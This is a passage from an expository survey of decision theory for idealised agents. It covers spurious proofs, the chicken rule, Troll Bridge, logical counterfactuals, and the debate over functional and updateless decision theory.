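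If every list starts with the highest possible utility, a proof that the agent won't take an act makes that act look as good as possible. The agent would then have to take an act that PA had proved it wouldn't take, which is impossible if PA is sound. Starting every list this way therefore has the same effect as the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen shows that for agents of this design, no other choice of starting points guarantees the best result whatever the true utilities are.

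Soares and Fallenstein describe a simpler agent that goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first act that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. A spurious proof can't mislead this agent about the act it takes. The agent has proved that if it takes the act, the outcome follows. It then takes the act, so if the theory is sound, the outcome must follow.

This safeguard works only if the agent is evaluating itself. Suppose the same search is used to find the best act for a trivial program that always outputs "Low", where "High" is worth 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. PA proves that the program never outputs "Medium", so it also proves that if the program outputs "Medium", it gets 3. The search may then recommend "Medium". Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would also count as an agent, and conclude that it's not at all clear that logical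 implication is the right way to determine what would happen.

### What the oracle contributes

An oracle for provability can't prevent spurious proofs by itself. It answers every question about whether PA proves a given sentence, so the agent will find any proof that exists. This closes the gap in the Löbian derivation, as Benson-Tilsen's agent with the badly chosen lists shows. The oracle does remove the arbitrary time limit on the search, so that the chicken rule and the search from best to worst give exact guarantees.

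No program can replace this oracle. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not to build a machine that finds it. But even with the oracle, the agent needs a proof about what its action leads to, and there may not be one if the world involves chance. According to *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, the algorithm also fails if utilities can be arbitrary real numbers, because it must be able to tell which of two utilities is higher.

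### Keeping the agent's code from its prover

One could instead give the prover no information about how the agent will choose. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggests that the agent number its decisions and, for each act, imagine a copy of itself that takes that act as soon as it reaches the decision with the current number. The agent then tries to prove which copy does best. The copy that takes ten gets $10, and no Löbian argument arises because the copy's choice doesn't depend on any proof.

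A commenter on the post objects that this brings back a "cartesian barrier", after Descartes's separation of the mind from the physical world, because the decision process stands outside the world it reasons about. This does no harm when the choice is between two bills on a table. But in Newcomb's problem, the predictor has examined the agent's actual program, and the prover has to establish that this program and the imagined copy would choose alike. Without access to the program, the prover can't connect the prediction with the choice, and the agent will probably take both boxes, as CDT recommends. If the prover does have the program, it may be able to prove what the agent will do, and spurious proofs can return.

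A designer could avoid this by listing all the agent's copies and replacing each one in the imagined world, but finding the copies is a large part of the problem. Benson-Tilsen grants that the agent in his set-up could evaluate arbitrary programs instead of itself and would get the right answers. He doesn't use this method because he wants to understand agents that can recognise their own copies by logical deduction.

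### When a proof-based agent does as well as possible

The search from best to worst has been proved optimal for decision problems that are provably extensional. A problem is extensional, or "fair", if the outcome depends only on which act the agent takes, not on the code that produced the act. It is provably extensional if this can be proved in provability logic, the logic of □. The choice between the two bills is provably extensional, and so is Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor that responds only to the agent's choice.

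The theorem concerns modal UDT, a proof-based agent described in provability logic. Take any other agent of this type and any provably extensional problem. As *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows, modal UDT does at least as well as the other agent if its theory is sound and can prove what the other agent does and what it gets. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose the theory proves that the other agent takes act *a* and gets outcome *o*.
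2. The outcome depends only on the act, so the theory also proves "If I take *a*, I get *o*".
3. Modal UDT searches from the best outcome down, so it stops at *o* at the latest.
4. It takes the act that its proof is about, so by soundness it gets the outcome the proof promises, which is at least as good as *o*.

The theory may have to be stronger than PA. One of the people who worked on this theory explains in a comment on the result that the agent doesn't need special axioms for each rival, because adding a sufficiently strong consistency axiom is enough. The weakest such axiom is "PA is consistent", the next is "PA does not prove that PA is inconsistent", and so on. Benja Fallenstein also checked that the result should hold for the version of modal UDT that uses the chicken rule.

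No single theory is strong enough for every fair problem. For any agent with a particular theory, someone can design a problem that computes what this agent would do, then pays anyone $5 for doing the same and $10 for doing something else. The problem is fair because the payment depends only on the act. The agent gets $5, while a program that always takes the other act gets $10. A second agent with a stronger theory can prove what the first one does and collect the $10, but someone can design a similar problem for the second agent.

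The theorem also doesn't cover problems that respond to the agent's reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game of Slepnev's in which a human and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human only remembers having heard that the agent is a very good predictor, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, since any higher number would get it nothing. A machine that could only write 5 would probably have made $5 against someone who knew this.

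## Troll Bridge: refusing an option because choosing it would show faulty logic

An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll underneath will blow it up if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10 to the agent, staying off the bridge is worth 0, and crossing and being blown up is worth −10. The agent has the protection against spurious proofs that worked in the five-and-ten problem, but it still proves that the bridge will blow up if it crosses, so it doesn't cross.

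Demski describes the case in the forum post *Troll Bridge* and credits it to Sam Eisenstat, a researcher at MIRI. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Nearly all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, so a program that crossed without reasoning about it would almost certainly get 10.

Before acting, this agent looks for a proof of what an action yields. It starts with the best payoff and works down, as in the five-and-ten problem, and at each payoff it checks crossing before staying. PA can always prove that staying yields 0, so the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that it yields 0.

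### The Löbian proof

Let B be the sentence "If the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument makes two assumptions and later discharges each one by making it the "if" part of a conclusion that no longer depends on it.

1. Assume that PA proves B.
2. Assume also that the agent crosses.
3. By the agent's code, PA has then proved that crossing yields 10 or that it yields 0.
4. The agent can't get two different payoffs, so from line 3 and B, PA can prove that the agent doesn't cross.
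5. PA therefore also proves "If the agent crosses, it gets 10", because its condition is provably false. The agent looks for this proof first and crosses if it finds it. PA can check all this, so PA proves that the agent crosses. With line 4, this makes PA inconsistent.
6. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
7. Discharge the assumption in line 2: if the agent crosses, it gets −10. This is B.
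8. Discharge the assumption in line 1: if PA proves B, then B. The argument used only the code of the agent and the troll, so PA can carry it out, and PA proves □B → B.
9. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

If PA is consistent, it can't also prove that crossing yields 10 or 0, so the agent stays and gets 0.

The post makes the two assumptions in the opposite order and applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter objects that this step isn't valid in general. If it were, PA could prove (□φ → φ) → φ for every φ, although some sentences of this form are false. The order above leaves neither assumption in force at line 9, so the objection doesn't apply.

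### A sensible refusal for a strange reason

By its own standards, the agent is right to refuse. It crosses only if it can prove that crossing is a good idea, and it can't prove that PA is consistent unless PA is inconsistent. Another commenter argues for staying this way: if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore proved its own consistency, which means it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up.

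The agent's certainty is odd. The agent cannot prove that the bridge is safe, which is a reason for doubt, but it concludes that the bridge would definitely blow up. It also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

Eisenstat's original example, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has two acts and no troll. Act 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and act 2 yields 5. The agent takes act 1 only if PA proves that act 1 yields 10. As in Troll Bridge, PA proves that if the agent takes act 1, it gets 0.

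Eisenstat devised the example to refute a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant about what would happen if a program chose differently. Roughly, the conjecture was that a short proof of "if A, then B" means B would happen if A did. *Counterfactual Induction* lists it among the first attempts to define such claims. Suppose Eisenstat's agent searches only proofs up to some length. PA still has a short proof that act 1 yields 0. Any proof that act 1 yields 10 must be longer than the limit, because the agent would otherwise find that proof and take act 1. The conjecture therefore implies that the agent would get 0 by taking act 1, although PA is presumably consistent and act 1 ought to yield 10. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a new version of the conjecture, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that as well.

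### An agent that can take risks

Unlike a proof-based agent, an EDT agent can weigh a small risk against a large gain. Suppose an EDT agent gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves and 0 to whatever PA refutes. It takes the act with the highest expected utility conditional on doing it, and stays if there is a tie. It also follows the probabilistic chicken rule, which makes it take any act to which it gives probability 0. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

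1. Assume that PA proves that crossing yields −10.
2. Assume also that the agent crosses. It was certain that crossing would yield −10, which is worse than staying, so it can't have crossed for the sake of expected utility. It must have used the chicken rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. Discharging both assumptions gives "if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing yields −10". PA can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing yields −10.

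The agent is therefore certain that crossing is worse, so it does not cross. The size of the loss makes no difference. Demski lowers it to 0.000001 and keeps the gain at 10, so crossing is worth the risk if the chance of success is above about one in ten million. The agent still refuses to cross, however confident it is that its logic is consistent.

A commenter points out that the first proof depends on a detail of the agent's code, because it fails if the agent crosses by default instead of staying. Demski responds by having the troll blow up the bridge in that case too, since crossing by default is also a dumb reason, but he says he hasn't checked the new proof in detail.

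A real program also can't know everything that PA proves. Before it finds the Löbian proof, it might cross because crossing looks like a good bet. But if it trusts the proofs it finds, it will stop crossing once it finds this one. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and time. Demski grants that using it here takes further assumptions, because a limited search may miss the proof.

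### Learning by crossing

A similar proof applies to learning agents that explore, meaning that they sometimes act at random to find out what happens. In this version, the troll also counts crossing at random as crossing for a dumb reason, so it blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if PA is inconsistent. If PA proves that crossing yields −10 in a given round, an agent that crosses in that round must be exploring or have faulty logic, and the bridge blows up either way. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that crossing yields −10. The agent therefore crosses only when it explores, so every crossing it observes yields −10, as PA proved.

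Demski regards exploration as a relative of the chicken rule. The chicken rule is "take an act if you have proved that you won't". One can change this to "take an act if its probability is very low", and then to "take a random act now and then", which is exploration. Each rule keeps the agent from ruling out an act in advance.

An agent that explores but doesn't reason logically can do better. If it starts out expecting a good result from crossing, it crosses in ordinary rounds, gets 10 each time, and keeps crossing. If it starts out pessimistic, it crosses only when exploring, so it may never learn that crossing in ordinary rounds is safe. The logical agent, by contrast, refuses to cross whatever its initial probabilities.

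Demski makes the more surprising claim that an agent that takes its probabilities from a logical inductor, the market in mathematical sentences, may cross safely for a long time, then one day find the Löbian proof and stop. The post omits the proof of this claim. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), also by Demski, sketches one for a similar agent, though he says he hasn't checked it in detail. Suppose that by day *n* the market has processed a proof that crossing on day *n* is bad, but the agent crosses anyway. If *n* is large enough, the market's prices roughly agree with the proofs it has processed, so the agent can't be crossing because crossing looks good. It must be exploring, so the bridge blows up. On late enough days, then, a proof that crossing is bad implies that it is bad, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

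Paul Christiano was not convinced, and urged care over "late enough" and the use of Löb's theorem. He suggested testing the argument on a market where one trader starts with 90% of the money and tries hard to get the agent to cross. Demski replied that if a sentence's price jumps to $1 as soon as it is proved, the proof would bankrupt this trader immediately.

*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) works through this suggestion, with payoffs of 1 for a safe crossing, 0.5 for staying and 0 for an explosion. If prices jump as Demski described, the agent probably does stop crossing. A standard logical inductor may fail too, because of a loophole in how it limits each trader's bets. The limit depends on how much the trader could lose, and nobody can lose by buying shares in a sentence that already has a proof. A trader can therefore buy enough of them to outweigh all the opposing bets. A proof that crossing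 is bad would then stop the agent from crossing, which is the connection required to apply Löb's theorem. The same loophole might also let spurious proofs of the five-and-ten kind mislead a logical inductor.

The post closes the loophole by capping the number of shares a trader can buy or sell at once. It then adds a rich trader, called the enforcer, that bets on a safe crossing whenever the price falls below 51 cents. The enforcer will spend its whole budget to keep the price above 50.5 cents. Staying is worth only 50 cents, so the agent crosses. Traders who bet against the enforcer lose money on average because crossings outside exploration succeed. A proof that crossing is bad would no longer be enough to stop the agent, so the Löbian argument fails.

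This solution is not fully proved. It assumes that news of successful crossings doesn't systematically arrive later than news of explosions, and it relies on a conjecture that a gambler who plays a losing game against a much richer opponent will almost certainly never catch up. The post calls the method "horribly hacky". The capped market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because some efficient traders can exploit it, although the post claims that all the theorems in the original paper still hold.

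### The dilemma of the chicken rule

Each of these logical agents relies on some form of the chicken rule. The proof-based agent has no explicit rule, but its search from the best payoff down has the same effect. The chicken rule lets an agent cross despite a proof that crossing is bad, but the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the rule.

Dropping the chicken rule would probably be worse than keeping it, because the agent would again be vulnerable to spurious proofs. These can mislead an agent even when nobody is trying to trick it, whereas Troll Bridge requires a troll that examines the agent's reasons. A designer who drops the rule needs some other protection. Demski suggests that this might take a full theory of logical counterfactuals, meaning an account of what would follow if the agent's program chose differently. He also allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard,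 and that we may have to accept agents that fail it.

### Whether the agent is making a mistake

One commenter on Demski's later post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) rejects the problem as badly posed because the argument involves assuming that a consistent system proves contradictory things. Demski replies that a proof may assume anything. He seems right, because the argument discharges both assumptions, and PA does prove that crossing yields −10. Whether the agent should act on this proof is a harder question.

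Eisenstat thinks the reasoning runs "causally backwards". The agent crosses because its search succeeds, but the proof goes from the crossing back to the search, and from there to the inconsistency of PA. When people ask what an act would cause, they consider only its effects, not what it reveals about its causes. An agent that reasoned this way would not conclude that crossing makes PA inconsistent.

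Demski compares the agent to a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she doesn't make the move. In reply to a commenter, Demski conceded that a move that already looks dumb can be good evidence that later moves will be dumb too. He still rejects circular reasoning, where the move looks dumb only because bad moves would follow it, and bad moves would follow only because it is dumb.

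Defenders of the agent answer that it has correctly worked out what kind of program it is. They argue that anyone who knew its code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion. Another commenter thinks this expectation is correct for a spectator but not for the agent while it is deciding, and Demski agrees.

The case against the agent seems stronger when the agent uses probabilities. A proof-based agent has a separate reason to stay, because it acts only on proof and can't prove that the bridge is safe. Demski admits that this agent's reasoning may be sound. The EDT agent could take a calculated risk, and it refuses only because of a proof that depends on its own willingness to accept that proof. A program that always crossed and had no chicken rule would get 10 with the same troll.

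Troll Bridge resembles the smoking lesion problem, an older objection to EDT. In that problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Smoking is therefore evidence of having the lesion, and critics say EDT wrongly advises against smoking. In both cases, an internal fault makes the agent more likely to take an act and separately causes harm, so the agent avoids the act because taking it would be evidence of the fault. Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". He thinks proof-based agents are in effect following EDT, because they too add the assumption that they take an act to what they know and work out what follows.

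Defenders of EDT often reply that a smoker who already feels the urge to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion from lighting a cigarette. A similar reply seems hard to make for Troll Bridge, where the agent's certainty comes from a proof about its own code and no earlier evidence could remove it. Demski has often defended EDT against objections of this kind, but says his defences don't work here.

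### Ways across the bridge

A proof-based agent that adds the axiom "PA is consistent" to PA can prove that crossing the original troll's bridge yields 10, so it crosses. But if the troll checks whether this stronger theory, rather than PA, is consistent, the agent will again refuse to cross.

Another idea is to loosen the connection between proofs and beliefs, as the capped market does. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski objects that this is unprincipled. Responding more fully to proofs would improve the agent's beliefs but stop it from crossing the bridge, and so far there is no independent reason to leave those beliefs worse than they could be.

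A commenter on *Troll Bridge* suggests the agent could stop thinking when it sees that a line of thought is dangerous, or erase its conclusions and start again. Demski replies that the Löbian proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its other beliefs were any good. Erasing a conclusion may not help either, because the agent might work out what it erased from the fact that it now avoids that line of thought.

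Policy selection, the method in Demski's 2017 post, also has the agent decide early. The agent runs a logical inductor briefly and uses its prices to choose a rule for acting on later prices. This solves several other problems, and shortening the early stage keeps more knowledge out of it. But the early stage has to keep getting longer for its choices to improve, so according to Demski's sketch, it eventually includes the Löbian proof.

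Demski's preferred proposal gives the agent a separate set of expectations about what would happen if it crossed or stayed, which need not follow from what it can prove. Suppose the agent expects 10 from crossing and 0 from staying. The Löbian argument assumes that PA proves that crossing yields −10, but this no longer implies that the agent stays, since it can still expect 10 from crossing. It may then cross for a good reason and arrive safely, so the argument fails and the proof that crossing yields −10 never appears. A troll could punish agents for using such expectations, but Demski thinks that this would amount to punishing everyone who doesn't follow EDT, and then nobody should cross.

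Eisenstat once favoured a permissive version of this idea, in which the separate expectations only have to be right about the act the agent actually takes. Demski argues on other grounds that they should equal the agent's conditional expectations, so he wants the two to agree in practice but not inside hypothetical arguments like the Löbian proof. It isn't clear how an agent could learn such expectations. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes one box never sees what two boxes would have paid, so it could go on believing forever that they would have paid more. Demski suggests replacing the expectations with bets that return the stake if the agent doesn't take the act in question. The prices of these bets don't have to follow proofs about the act's consequences. In 2021 he had not yet constructed a working version of either idea.

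## Logical counterfactuals: what would follow if a fixed program chose otherwise

Demski's remedy for Troll Bridge relies on expectations about crossing and staying that need not follow from the agent's proofs. The remedy is incomplete without a way to tell which expectations are correct. This is hard to provide because the acts may be mathematically impossible. A deterministic program with a fixed input has only one possible output, just as 6288 + 1048 has only one sum. To compare ten options, the program has to suppose ten different outputs, and nine of those suppositions contradict mathematics.

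The program can still suppose that it gives each possible output, since it doesn't yet know which one is its own. But its designer has to decide what it should conclude from each supposition. These conclusions are logical counterfactuals, claims about what would be the case if a mathematical fact, such as a program's output, were different.

### A program and its copy

Suppose a program plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both run the same code on the same input, so their outputs must match. The program therefore does best if both cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein use this game to show why the program needs a different kind of "if" from the usual ones.

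Under ordinary implication, any "if" statement with a false condition is true, which caused the problem with the $5 and $10 bills. If the program in fact defects, "If the program cooperates, it gets 1,000" is true whatever cooperating would pay. Mathematicians use a richer "if" in proofs by contradiction, where whatever follows from the supposition would be the case, even a contradiction. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* gives the example that if there were a largest prime, there would be a prime larger than it. This "if" doesn't help either, because a program that reasoned this way about an output it doesn't give could derive any payoff.

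CDT's counterfactuals do give definite payoffs. The program's act doesn't cause the copy's act, so CDT holds the copy's act fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1. So the program defects, as does its copy, and each gets 1. The calculation includes cases where one cooperates and the other defects, which can't happen unless a machine malfunctions.

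If a CDT program could rewrite itself before being copied, it would make itself cooperate, because this would cause the copy to cooperate too. After being copied, it would reject the same change, because the change could no longer affect the copy. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that letting such a program improve its own decision theory wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the program would cooperate with future copies but not with anyone who already had its original code.

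### Setting the output of a function

Functional decision theory (FDT) has the program ask what would happen if the function it computes had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares state the rule as

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E( V | do( *FDT(P, G, x)* = a ) ).

P contains the agent's probabilities, x is what it has observed, and V is the value of the outcome. G is a graph that shows which facts, including mathematical ones, depend on which others. E is the expected value, and argmaxₐ gives the act *a* that makes it highest.

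The "do" operation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. It sets one node of the graph to a chosen value, recalculates everything that depends on that node, and leaves the rest alone. CDT applies the operation to the agent's physical act. FDT applies it to a node that stands for the output of the agent's decision function. The definition isn't circular, because the agent needs a name for this node but doesn't need to know its value in advance.

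In the game against the copy, both players' acts depend on that one node:

1. Set the node to "cooperate". Both programs cooperate, and the agent gets 2.
2. Set the node to "defect". Both programs defect, and the agent gets 1.
3. The first result is better, so the function's output is "cooperate".

The agent cooperates without caring at all about what the copy gets.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the connection between the two programs subjunctive dependence. Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both add 6288 and 1048. Neither causes the other's answer, but both answers depend on the same sum. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours have no such connection, because one would still be pink if the other's buyer had chosen green.

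Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent can't avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if it used a *different* function. The predictor has studied the function the agent actually uses, so the agent would still have to imagine the predictor forecasting as if that function behaved like the other one. Schwarz asks why the agent couldn't simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who cooperates", which is possible. In the copy game this could work if the agent also held fixed that its opponent is a copy. But it would still need a rule for deciding which connections to hold fixed, and a theory of logical counterfactuals consists mostly of such a rule.

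### From timeless to updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, set out in 2010, already contained FDT's central idea, that agents should choose as if they were determining the result of their computation. Soares and Fallenstein credit Spohn with discovering the idea independently.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, combines this idea with choosing a policy, a complete plan that assigns an act to every possible observation. The agent judges policies by the probabilities it held before observing anything, then takes the act that the best policy assigns to what it has observed. In 1994, the philosopher David Gauthier had already argued for choosing whole policies.

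Updateless agents respond to blackmail differently from CDT and EDT agents. Suppose a blackmailer has a secret that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim pays $1,000 within a day. She can't stop the program once it starts, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Once it is running, CDT and EDT agents both pay, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. An updateless agent compares the policy of paying, which attracts blackmail, with the policy of refusing, which normally prevents it. If the blackmailer has an error rate *e* and sometimes threatens people who won't pay, refusing costs $1,000,000 × *e* on average. The agent therefore refuses whenever *e* is below 0.1%, even after being threatened.

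Yudkowsky and Soares get the same result from their formula by letting an observation change which node the agent sets. An agent that has received the threat sets the node for "my output on seeing this threat", which also affects whether the threat arrives. They prefer a version that chooses policies, though they expect the two versions to differ only in some problems with several agents. Demski later described FDT as an umbrella term for this family of theories and said the term was deliberately vague, at least in part.

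### What else changes with the output

The rule requires a graph of logical dependence, which Yudkowsky and Soares assume the agent already has. They call learning this graph from observation perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The graph matters, for example, when the opponent is a slightly unreliable copy that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If the graph includes this connection, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. If it doesn't, the agent defects. The agent therefore has to find the connection even if the opponent's code is in another programming language or deliberately obscure.

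It is also unclear how far supposing a different output in one problem should change the program's outputs in others. Suppose FDT in fact recommends one act in Newcomb's problem and another in the blackmail case. Schwarz asks whether an agent that supposes a different output in Newcomb's problem may hold the output in the blackmail case fixed. If not, the agent could choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in an unrelated problem.

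Like the agents in the five-and-ten problem, proof-based UDT searches for proofs, and it doesn't need a graph. A proof that a policy leads to some outcome must account for every copy of the agent, wherever it is and whatever it looks like, so nobody has to list the copies beforehand. But the method fails for the 80% copy, whose behaviour involves chance, so no act provably leads to a definite payoff. An agent that proves too much about its own choice can also find spurious proofs.

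Garrabrant's conjecture about proof length was an attempt to keep the proofs but trust only the short ones. This seems right for the two bills, but it fails in Eisenstat's two-act problem, the forerunner of Troll Bridge, because the wrong payoff has a short proof.

A program that hasn't worked out its own output can instead assign a probability to each possible output and use probabilities conditional on each one. This handles the 80% copy. Schwarz objects that if an agent supposes a false mathematical claim but stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic, its probabilities break the usual rules of probability. That may be tolerable for an agent that is still calculating, since a logical inductor's prices break those rules too. But once the agent is certain of its output, probabilities conditional on any other output are undefined.

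Conditional probabilities can also mislead an agent that is still uncertain. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of the following holds:

- She has no termites, and she will pay.
- She has termites, and she won't pay.

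Once she has the letter, paying would prove that there are no termites, and refusing would prove that there are. EDT therefore recommends paying, although the payment does nothing about termites. She could avoid paying by choosing a policy before any letter arrived, because a policy of paying costs her $1,000 whenever the house has no termites and never saves her anything. But choosing a policy in advance doesn't solve Troll Bridge, where the agent's conditional expectations come from a proof about its own code.

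### Betting against one's own counterfactuals

Demski nevertheless thinks that what an agent expects to happen *if it were to take* an action should equal what it expects *given that* it takes the action. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he claims he can make any agent whose two expectations differ lose money.

Suppose a CDT agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. The agent nearly always takes both boxes but has a 10% chance of taking only one, perhaps because it sometimes explores. Given that it takes one box, the probability that the million is there is 90%. But the overall probability is only 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, and CDT uses this figure to evaluate both acts.

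1. Before the choice, a bookmaker offers a contract for 80 cents that pays $1 if the million is there. If the agent takes both boxes, he cancels the contract and refunds the 80 cents. The contract has a 10% chance of staying in force and is then worth 90 cents, so the agent expects to gain one cent. It is therefore willing to pay a fee of half a cent for the offer.
2. At the time of the choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for 30 cents if the agent takes one box. According to CDT, the contract would be worth only 18 cents in that case, so selling it looks better than keeping it.
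3. If the agent takes one box, it sells the contract and loses 50.5 cents in all on the bets. If it takes both boxes, it loses the half-cent fee.

The agent loses money on the bets whatever it does. The argument assumes that the agent gives every act a positive probability and that the bets don't affect the original decision. This example also assumes that the agent judges each offer separately, since it would refuse the first if it foresaw the second, and that it can still decide whether to sell when it takes one box by exploring.

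The first premise limits the argument most. The fee can't exceed the agent's expected gain from the contract, and that gain shrinks as the act becomes less probable. A bookmaker can therefore guarantee only a tiny profit from mistaken expectations about a rare act, and none from an act with probability zero. An agent that knows its own output assigns probability zero to every other output, so the argument doesn't apply where logical counterfactuals are hardest to define. The argument seems stronger against CDT, when combined with the loss that Oesterheld and Conitzer derived from the seller's boxes.

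The argument also changed Eisenstat's mind. He had hoped his permissive theory could treat expectations about untaken acts as subjective, much as probability theory lets people start from different beliefs. But this allows an agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and according to Demski, Eisenstat eventually accepted that such an agent can lose money in the way the argument describes.

### Choosing the box with the bomb

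Most critics object to what FDT tells people to do. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) describes a case in which you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put a bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She left a note saying she had predicted that you would take the right box. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

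Under FDT, you should take the left box. If your decision function returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and left out the bomb, and you would save $100. MacAskill thinks this violates the basic principle that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the best one.

In reply, Demski argues that a decision problem should specify how agents get into the situation, and that one should judge a policy over all the resulting cases. A policy of taking the left box saves $100 almost every time and leads to a fiery death once in a trillion trillion cases. By that standard, it is the better policy unless avoiding such a death is worth more than $10²⁶. A commenter adds that the answer depends on what the simulated person sees. If the simulated person sees no bomb, he will take the left box. A real person who sees one then knows that the predictor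 made a mistake, and UDT also recommends that he take the right box.

MacAskill replies to Demski that an agent shouldn't use its old probabilities once it knows better. Suppose you thought you preferred avocado sandwiches but have since found that you prefer hummus. He argues that, by your old beliefs, you should choose avocado. This seems to misunderstand the theory, because a policy can depend on what you learn. As Demski points out, "Eat whichever I turn out to like" does better by your old beliefs than "Always eat avocado". The bomb case is harder because the best policy there requires an act that you know will kill you.

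Schwarz calls it "insane" to refuse a blackmailer who asks for $1 and would otherwise ruin you, if you know you will never face a similar choice again. He admits this is not much of an argument, since neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He also describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. The man's father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have existed, and he values existing even miserably. Under FDT, he should therefore have children, which gives him a worse life than a CDT agent would have. A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepts this result and holds that a winning agent would have the children.

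### Who does better

Defenders of FDT say that its followers end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on which cases one compares. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better, but in the general population those who would refuse may do better because fewer blackmailers threaten them.

He would get the same protection by changing what an agent wants. An agent too proud to give in can refuse blackmail under CDT, and one that cares about its copy can cooperate with it. MacAskill suggests using CDT to evaluate characters as well as acts. Defecting can then be the right act even if it is best to have a cooperative character. Both proposals explain why a designer might build a cooperative program, but neither makes it rational for a selfish program to cooperate with its copy.

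Yudkowsky and Soares know of no "fair" problem in which FDT does worse than a rival. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem, but admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. MacAskill considers the argument weak without a definition. A critic writing in 2026 imagined a government that tortures anyone who believes in FDT. Defenders call such cases unfair because, as a commenter on that critique points out, one can invent such a punishment for any decision theory.

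### Deciding what counts as the same function

MacAskill's other objections concern subjunctive dependence itself. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take both. She doesn't run anything like the agent's decision function, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes, although much of FDT's appeal was that it recommended taking one. Demski suggested accepting this result. MacAskill also imagines gradually making a simple physical cause, such as a lesion, more like a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would require FDT to switch from taking two boxes to taking one.

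MacAskill also compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The two compute the same thing if the sign has the opposite meaning in the foreign country, and different things if it has the same meaning. He thinks there is no further fact about which interpretation is right, and therefore no fact about whether a predictor runs your algorithm. Under a loose enough interpretation, part of the US economy might happen to run it too.

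Proof-based UDT avoids some of this difficulty. If a program describes the world completely, one can prove how the foreign calculator's display depends on the ordinary one's without deciding whether they run the same algorithm. But somebody still has to choose a program to describe the physical world. The objection seems serious for the version with a graph. MacAskill says FDT is a "promissory note" until someone explains which facts should change with the output.

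### No accepted theory

The idea has reached academic philosophy. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) presented FDT as a solution to counterexamples to both CDT and EDT. But no account of logical counterfactuals seems to be generally accepted. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* (2026) describes the debate over FDT as an impasse in which neither side will give up its intuitions.

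Whether CDT has the same problem is still disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a CDT agent in a deterministic world can also take only one act and has to imagine taking the others. They think that if FDT agents are deluded about controlling a mathematical function, CDT agents are equally deluded about controlling their acts. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) rejects the comparison. On this view, CDT holds fixed only the facts about which things causally depend on the act, not the initial conditions of the universe, so a CDT agent never has to imagine doing one act when the initial conditions determine another.

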